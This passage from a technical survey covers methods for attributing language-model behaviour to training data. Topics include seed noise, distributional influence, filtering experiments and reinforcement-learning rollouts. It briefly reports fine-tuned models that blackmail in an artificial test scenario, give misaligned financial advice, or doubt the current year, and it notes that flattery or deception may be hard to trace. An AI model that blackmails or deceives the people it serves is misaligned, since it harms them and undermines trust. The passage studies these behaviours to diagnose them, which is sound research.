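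The results on RTE support the same conclusion. Grad-Dot's squared error was 16 times that of the better TracIn-CP version, yet their rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.459 and 0.460. Hard examples also seem to stay hard from one pre-training run to the next. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared the learning curves of single examples across five runs. An example's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples.

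In an invented case, a model trains on four different datasets, and a predictor estimates its final loss on three test questions.

| Dataset | Easy: real | Easy: predicted | Medium: real | Medium: predicted | Hard: real | Hard: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

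Within every row, the predictor ranks the questions correctly, so the final-step Spearman correlation is 1. The LDS instead compares the rows. For each question, the squared gaps between the real and predicted ranks of the datasets add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0, and the predictor is useless for choosing a dataset. Predicting the average loss for each question would halve the mean squared error, even though the predictor's 0.025 looks small.

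Simfluence fits separate coefficients for each test example, so it can learn from the fitting runs where that example's loss usually ends up. TracIn-CP lacks this information, so some of Simfluence's large lead on RTE may come from predicting which test examples end with high loss. A fairer baseline would predict each test example's average final loss over the fitting runs. A simulator that beats this baseline must have learned something about the effects of the training data.

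The LDS avoids this problem, but it considers only rankings, so a predictor could overestimate every effect tenfold and still score 1.

### What averaging over seeds hides

Random seeds limit the LDS that even a perfect predictor can reach. Let $V_D$ be the variance in results that comes from the choice of subset, $V_S$ the variance that comes from the seed, and $m$ the number of retrainings averaged for each subset. The correlation between the true averages and the measured results is then

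$$\sqrt{\frac{V_D}{V_D + V_S/m}}$$

For the image classifier of Vary and colleagues, where $V_S$ was about 3.4 times $V_D$, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.86 with ten. For their language model, the limit is 0.92 with one retraining. These are ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly. An LDS of 0.45 could therefore be close to the best possible in one study and mediocre in another, so papers that report the score should also estimate its limit.

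Averaging over seeds reduces noise but discards information about how much the results vary. Suppose that models trained on one dataset always give 5% misaligned answers, while models trained on another give none for 19 seeds out of 20 and 100% for the remaining seed. Both datasets average 5%, but a developer who trains only once would probably want to know which of the two they were using.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore restate the goal of attribution as predicting the whole distribution of outcomes. If $P_S$ is the distribution of a target's result over seeds after training on $S$, the distributional influence of example $z$ is

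$$\Delta\big(P_S,\; P_{S \setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ can be any measure of the difference between two distributions. Taking the difference in means gives the usual average influence. One can also take the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the version they use is

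$$\sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}$$

Suppose the loss on a question has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Removing example A raises the mean to 1.4 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, while removing example B raises the mean to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 0.8. A's average influence is four times B's, but removing A shifts the loss distribution by a smaller Wasserstein distance (0.40, compared with 0.61 for B).

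In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more variable. On handwritten digits, they picked out training images whose removal should change the variance a lot and the average very little, and retraining without them confirmed this. Finding such images would not improve a method's ordinary linear datamodeling score (LDS), because the score tests only average influence. They propose also computing the LDS with other distances, which would take almost no extra computation.

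Fixing the random seed does not always isolate the effect of removing examples, because changing the size of the dataset can shift the step at which every later example appears, and small differences early in training can lead to a very different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared fixing the seed with averaging over seeds by using influence functions to remove 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Removing the images that looked most harmful on average over ten seeds improved accuracy more than removing a separate set chosen for each seed. MAGIC's high scores do not conflict with this result, because MAGIC avoids the shift by setting an example's weight to zero and keeping its place in the batch.

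Noise also explains much of why attribution methods predict leave-one-out retraining poorly. In a test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, predicted and real results were almost uncorrelated for single models but clearly correlated when averaged over many seeds. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ in the average takes roughly $16\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs on each dataset, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of results between seeds. If the shift is a tenth of $\sigma$, that means about 1,600 runs with the example and 1,600 without it.

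Most simulators predict average outcomes because they are fitted by minimising squared error. Researchers could fit a second predictor to the first one's squared errors to estimate how much the outcome varies for a given dataset. The runs used to fit the simulator would already contain the data needed, provided that they used different seeds.

### The effect of one example in pre-training

There are few real measurements of how a single example affects pre-training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. Each copy was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a text that contained a 194-token passage. The passage was about a person mentioned four times in the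 training data, about an invented person, or made of random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged. This gave 24 pairs of a changed and an unchanged run, and the two runs in each pair were bit-for-bit identical until the replacement.

Fifty steps later, the models trained on a prose passage predicted it better than the models trained on the other passage did. This advantage appeared in all eight seeds and was 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.04 makes each token about 4% more probable on average.) By the end of training, the differences were +0.010 and −0.009, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

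The evidence that the effect faded is much better for the passage about the invented person than for the one about the real person. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025 nats, so it would probably have detected the original advantage of 0.039 if that had survived. For the real person, the difference had to be 0.079 nats to have the same chance of being detected, so the experiment would probably have missed the original advantage of 0.044 even if all of it had survived.

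Speck and Shepard compared the two prose conditions with each other, because comparing each model only with its twin could have made unrelated drift look like an effect of the passage. A model and its twin differed in all the replaced text, not only in the passage, and later drifted apart in ways unrelated to what the passage taught. At the end of training, one group of changed models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never been trained on. Comparing the two prose conditions removed this drift.

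The replacement also moved the model's parameters. A changed model ended up 44% as far from its twin as models with different seeds were from each other. But mixing the parameters of a model and its twin in varying proportions raised the loss only 3% as much as mixing those of models with different seeds. Random characters moved the parameters about as far as prose did. Distance in parameter space is therefore a bad measure of influence, because a tiny disturbance can move a model's parameters a long way while barely changing its behaviour.

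The study covers one small model, one early step and one pair of prose passages, and Speck and Shepard had not planned in advance to measure fading. Still, it shows that little is left to predict at the end of a long run. A simulator that predicted a clear final effect from one early text would most likely be wrong, and eight seeds would be too few to test a prediction of a smaller effect. Predicting the loss soon after the text appears is more feasible. Influence on a finished model is easier to measure for large groups of examples.

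### From random subsets to chosen ones

Accuracy figures for large groups can also mislead because researchers usually test predictors on random groups, while users choose which documents to remove. Suppose that 50 documents state the same fact and the model can learn it from any one of them. A random half of the data leaves out all 50 with a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion, so the model learns the fact in practically every test run. A predictor that assigns the documents no effect would make almost no errors in these tests, but it would be wrong when a developer removes all 50 together.

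A datamodel would give each document a weight close to zero. An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal the problem because the test subsets come from the same distribution as the fitting runs.

Choosing examples by their estimated influence adds another error, because the highest estimates mostly belong to examples with the largest errors in their favour. For example, if true influences have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in their estimates are independent of them with a standard deviation of 2, both with mean zero, an additive predictor using these estimates has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, with the real results over random subsets. If both quantities are also normally distributed, an example's true influence is on average a fifth of its estimate, so removing the top-ranked group has a fifth of the predicted effect. Shrinking the estimates can correct the predicted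 size of the effect, but it doesn't improve the ranking.

The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues passed this harder test on CIFAR-10, but they predicted a model's outputs on single photographs, and many of those outputs depended on few training images. A language model's broad tendencies may not depend on any small group of training examples.

### When filtering changes nothing

In 2026 Rosser and Lee tested whether they could use attribution to remove such habits. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents from the model's own fine-tuning data. They looked at seven behaviours, including using bold text, leaning liberal, refusing harmful requests and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour they scored every document, removed the highest-scoring tenth or quarter, and fine-tuned again.

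The scores came from a language model that read the documents, a probe (a simple classifier of the model's activations), methods based on changes in activations, and EK-FAC. For most behaviours, removing the documents that any of these ranked highest reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined words such as "feelings" with "valid", but removing the 10% that a method ranked highest did not make the model use such combinations less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted the bold markup from the training data, and the model used bold text just as often.

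Researchers checked the methods on an easier case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and removed half of the combined set.

| Removal by | Share of removed documents that were financial advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
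| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0% |

The methods can work when the cause is concentrated in one recognisable kind of document. EK-FAC removed more of the financial advice than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less, so counting the "correct" documents a method finds is not a reliable substitute for retraining. With 800 answers per model, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could be due to chance.

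Rosser and Lee suspect that filtering failed for the broader habits because the model had already picked them up in an earlier stage of training, as parts of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Training only on coding problems produced all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Refusal was also the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced, and adding the highest-ranked refusal documents to the coding data brought it back. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model that hadn't gone through the earlier stage. These results are decent evidence for their explanation, although it could also be that every document contributes a little to the effect.

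The experiment has weaknesses. The fine-tuned model gave usable, assistant-like answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so some of the measured behaviour may reflect how well each run turned the model into an assistant. One apparent success, a probe that reduced talk of ethical frameworks, came from a run that had mostly failed to produce an assistant. A reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold formatting from the right documents did help. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original test, perhaps because the questions differed. Another reader suggested the features that bring out a persona are spread across the text in ways people can't interpret.

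In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers, on an early version of Gemini 3 Flash. They used 10,000 prompts with answers written by another Gemini model. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect. But when the researchers kept those prompts and replaced their answers with ones from other models, the doubts disappeared. They found the same pattern for blackmail in an artificial test scenario, using 540 role-play prompts.

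Removing documents is a different counterfactual from replacing them. After a removal, the remaining Gemini answers still train the model towards the same behaviour, and no data teaches it a different one. Google DeepMind argues that attribution based on removing a few examples suits behaviours that depend on those examples, but not behaviours that any large enough part of the data would produce.

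Neither study tested a learned simulator. A simulator has one advantage here because it learns from real retrainings, so it could correctly predict that removing a tenth of the data will change nothing. But it would learn little else from the usual fitting runs, which train on random halves of the data. Suppose a model shows a habit once its training set contains 200 of 5,000 suitable documents. Each random half contains about 2,500 of them, give or take 35, so the habit appears in every fitting run and the simulator cannot learn the number below which it disappears. To learn that, it would need fitting runs that include very small training sets and sets that lack whole categories.

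A datamodel could also represent replacements. In its membership vector, 1 could mean that an answer came from one model and 0 that it came from another, with the prompt present in both cases. The regression would stay the same. In Google DeepMind's experiments, doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, so an additive predictor might work reasonably well for that behaviour. Blackmail appeared with a smaller share of Gemini answers and varied more between runs, so it would probably be harder to fit.

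### Repetition and distractors

Real training data repeats facts in many wordings and surrounds them with similar text on other subjects. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary these properties one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts, so the model could learn each fact only from the documents that stated it. Some facts were functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects into queues.

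If $N$ documents state a fact, the score is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top $N$. On the function task with 50 facts, raising $N$ from 1 to 50 cut TRAK's score from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods never scored above 0.35. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents in the same format as the test questions but about irrelevant functions. These reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero at every $N$ and lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

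BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, did well throughout because each fact had distinctive names. A method could therefore score high on this benchmark by matching words, without using any information about the model.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how gradient methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few tokens may state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss is

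$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for a token that the model has learned to predict with $p = 0.99$ and 0.8 for an uninformative token with $p = 0.2$, so the uninformative token counts 80 times as much relative to the gradient on the right. As the model learns a fact better, the words it learned the fact from contribute less to the score.

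The remedy is to use the gradient without this factor and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised Grad-Dot's score from 0.01 to 1.00. Either change alone raised it only to 0.30–0.35.

The benchmark measures whether a method finds documents that state the fact, not whether removing those documents would change the model. With 50 documents per fact, removing any one probably has almost no effect, and a method that reports this correctly may get a low score. Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on a separate collection of facts, removing the highest-ranked documents and measuring how far accuracy fell. Dropping the factor increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The correction to the loss therefore helps find documents that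 affect the model's accuracy, while choosing the top tokens made much less difference in this test.

The benchmark has not been used on learned simulators, so the predictions here are based on their designs. Distractors should not mislead a datamodel, because it does not use the documents' text, but repetition would drive its weights towards zero, as described above. Simulators that take the text as input should handle repetition better, since they can give all 50 documents similar scores. However, distractors are more likely to mislead them, especially if the embedding of a whole document mostly reflects its format and topic.

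### When the model produces its own training data

All the methods so far assume that one can change part of the training data and keep the rest the same. In reinforcement learning, this is impossible in principle. The model writes responses, called rollouts, a reward function scores them, and the model trains on the results. If $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters at step $t$ and $D_t$ the rollouts of that step, then

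$$D_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$$

where $\pi_{\theta_t}$ is the model's distribution over responses and $U$ is the training update. Removing a rollout changes the parameters, which changes the next rollouts, and so on. The counterfactual run trains on responses that do not exist in the original one.

Small effects can grow when a model trains on its own responses. If a phrase appears in 1% of responses and the reward makes it 1.1 times as common at each step, it will appear in 6.7% of responses after 20 steps. If one early rollout raises the starting rate to 1.1%, the figure will be 7.4%. The difference grows from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points because the model keeps producing more examples of the phrase to train on. In the pre-training runs of Speck and Shepard, by contrast, the batches after the changed one were the same in both runs, and the effect on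 the passage faded.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested gradient methods in this setting with an evaluation tool called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, the model went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The methods had to find the rollouts that received it. A closely related earlier experiment showed that such rollouts do cause the behaviour. Removing them and retraining lowered it by 15 to 35 percentage points in all three seeds, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

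The best targeted method found the boosted rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but this doesn't show that targeting helped. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradient, with no information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and matched or beat every targeted method in two of three seeds.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains this. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses all earn a reward of 0, none of them affects the model. If one earns a bonus of 8, the adjusted rewards are 1.5 for that response and −0.5 for each of the others. A bonus can therefore create a gradient where there might have been none, so the steps with large gradients are those in which the model was learning. Among those steps, every method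 was about as good as random choice, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient.

Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each rollout. Another problem was that the model being analysed already gave "QZXBT" in over 80% of responses. Responses without it were unusual for the model, so the model's average log-probability for a response identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. The scores in the table are corrected for this and give the chance that a method ranks a response with the behaviour above one without it, where guessing would score 0.5.

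| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The results from seed 1 alone would suggest that the direction of the gradient identifies the behaviour, while those from seed 0 alone would suggest that it doesn't. Even with the same trained model, a new sample of responses lowered the seed 1 result from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than guessing. A study with one seed and one sample could therefore have reported either conclusion with an acceptable confidence interval.

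For every seed, the gradient of the "QZXBT" token pointed in a similar direction to a target gradient when the target came from real responses containing the token. Yu and colleagues also found useful information in a few tokens, which was lost when they averaged over a document, so scoring short spans of text may be more promising than scoring whole responses. However, Nautiyal tested a single planted word, which a simple text search would have found. Flattery or deception may not be confined to a few recognisable tokens.

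A learned simulator for reinforcement learning would need different inputs, because each run generates its own rollouts and they can't be listed in advance. The simulator could instead learn from runs that vary the things developers choose, such as the prompts, the reward function and the starting model. It would then predict the total effect of a change, including its effect on later rollouts. The little evidence so far is discouraging, since the forecaster that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on past runs failed on reinforcement learning.
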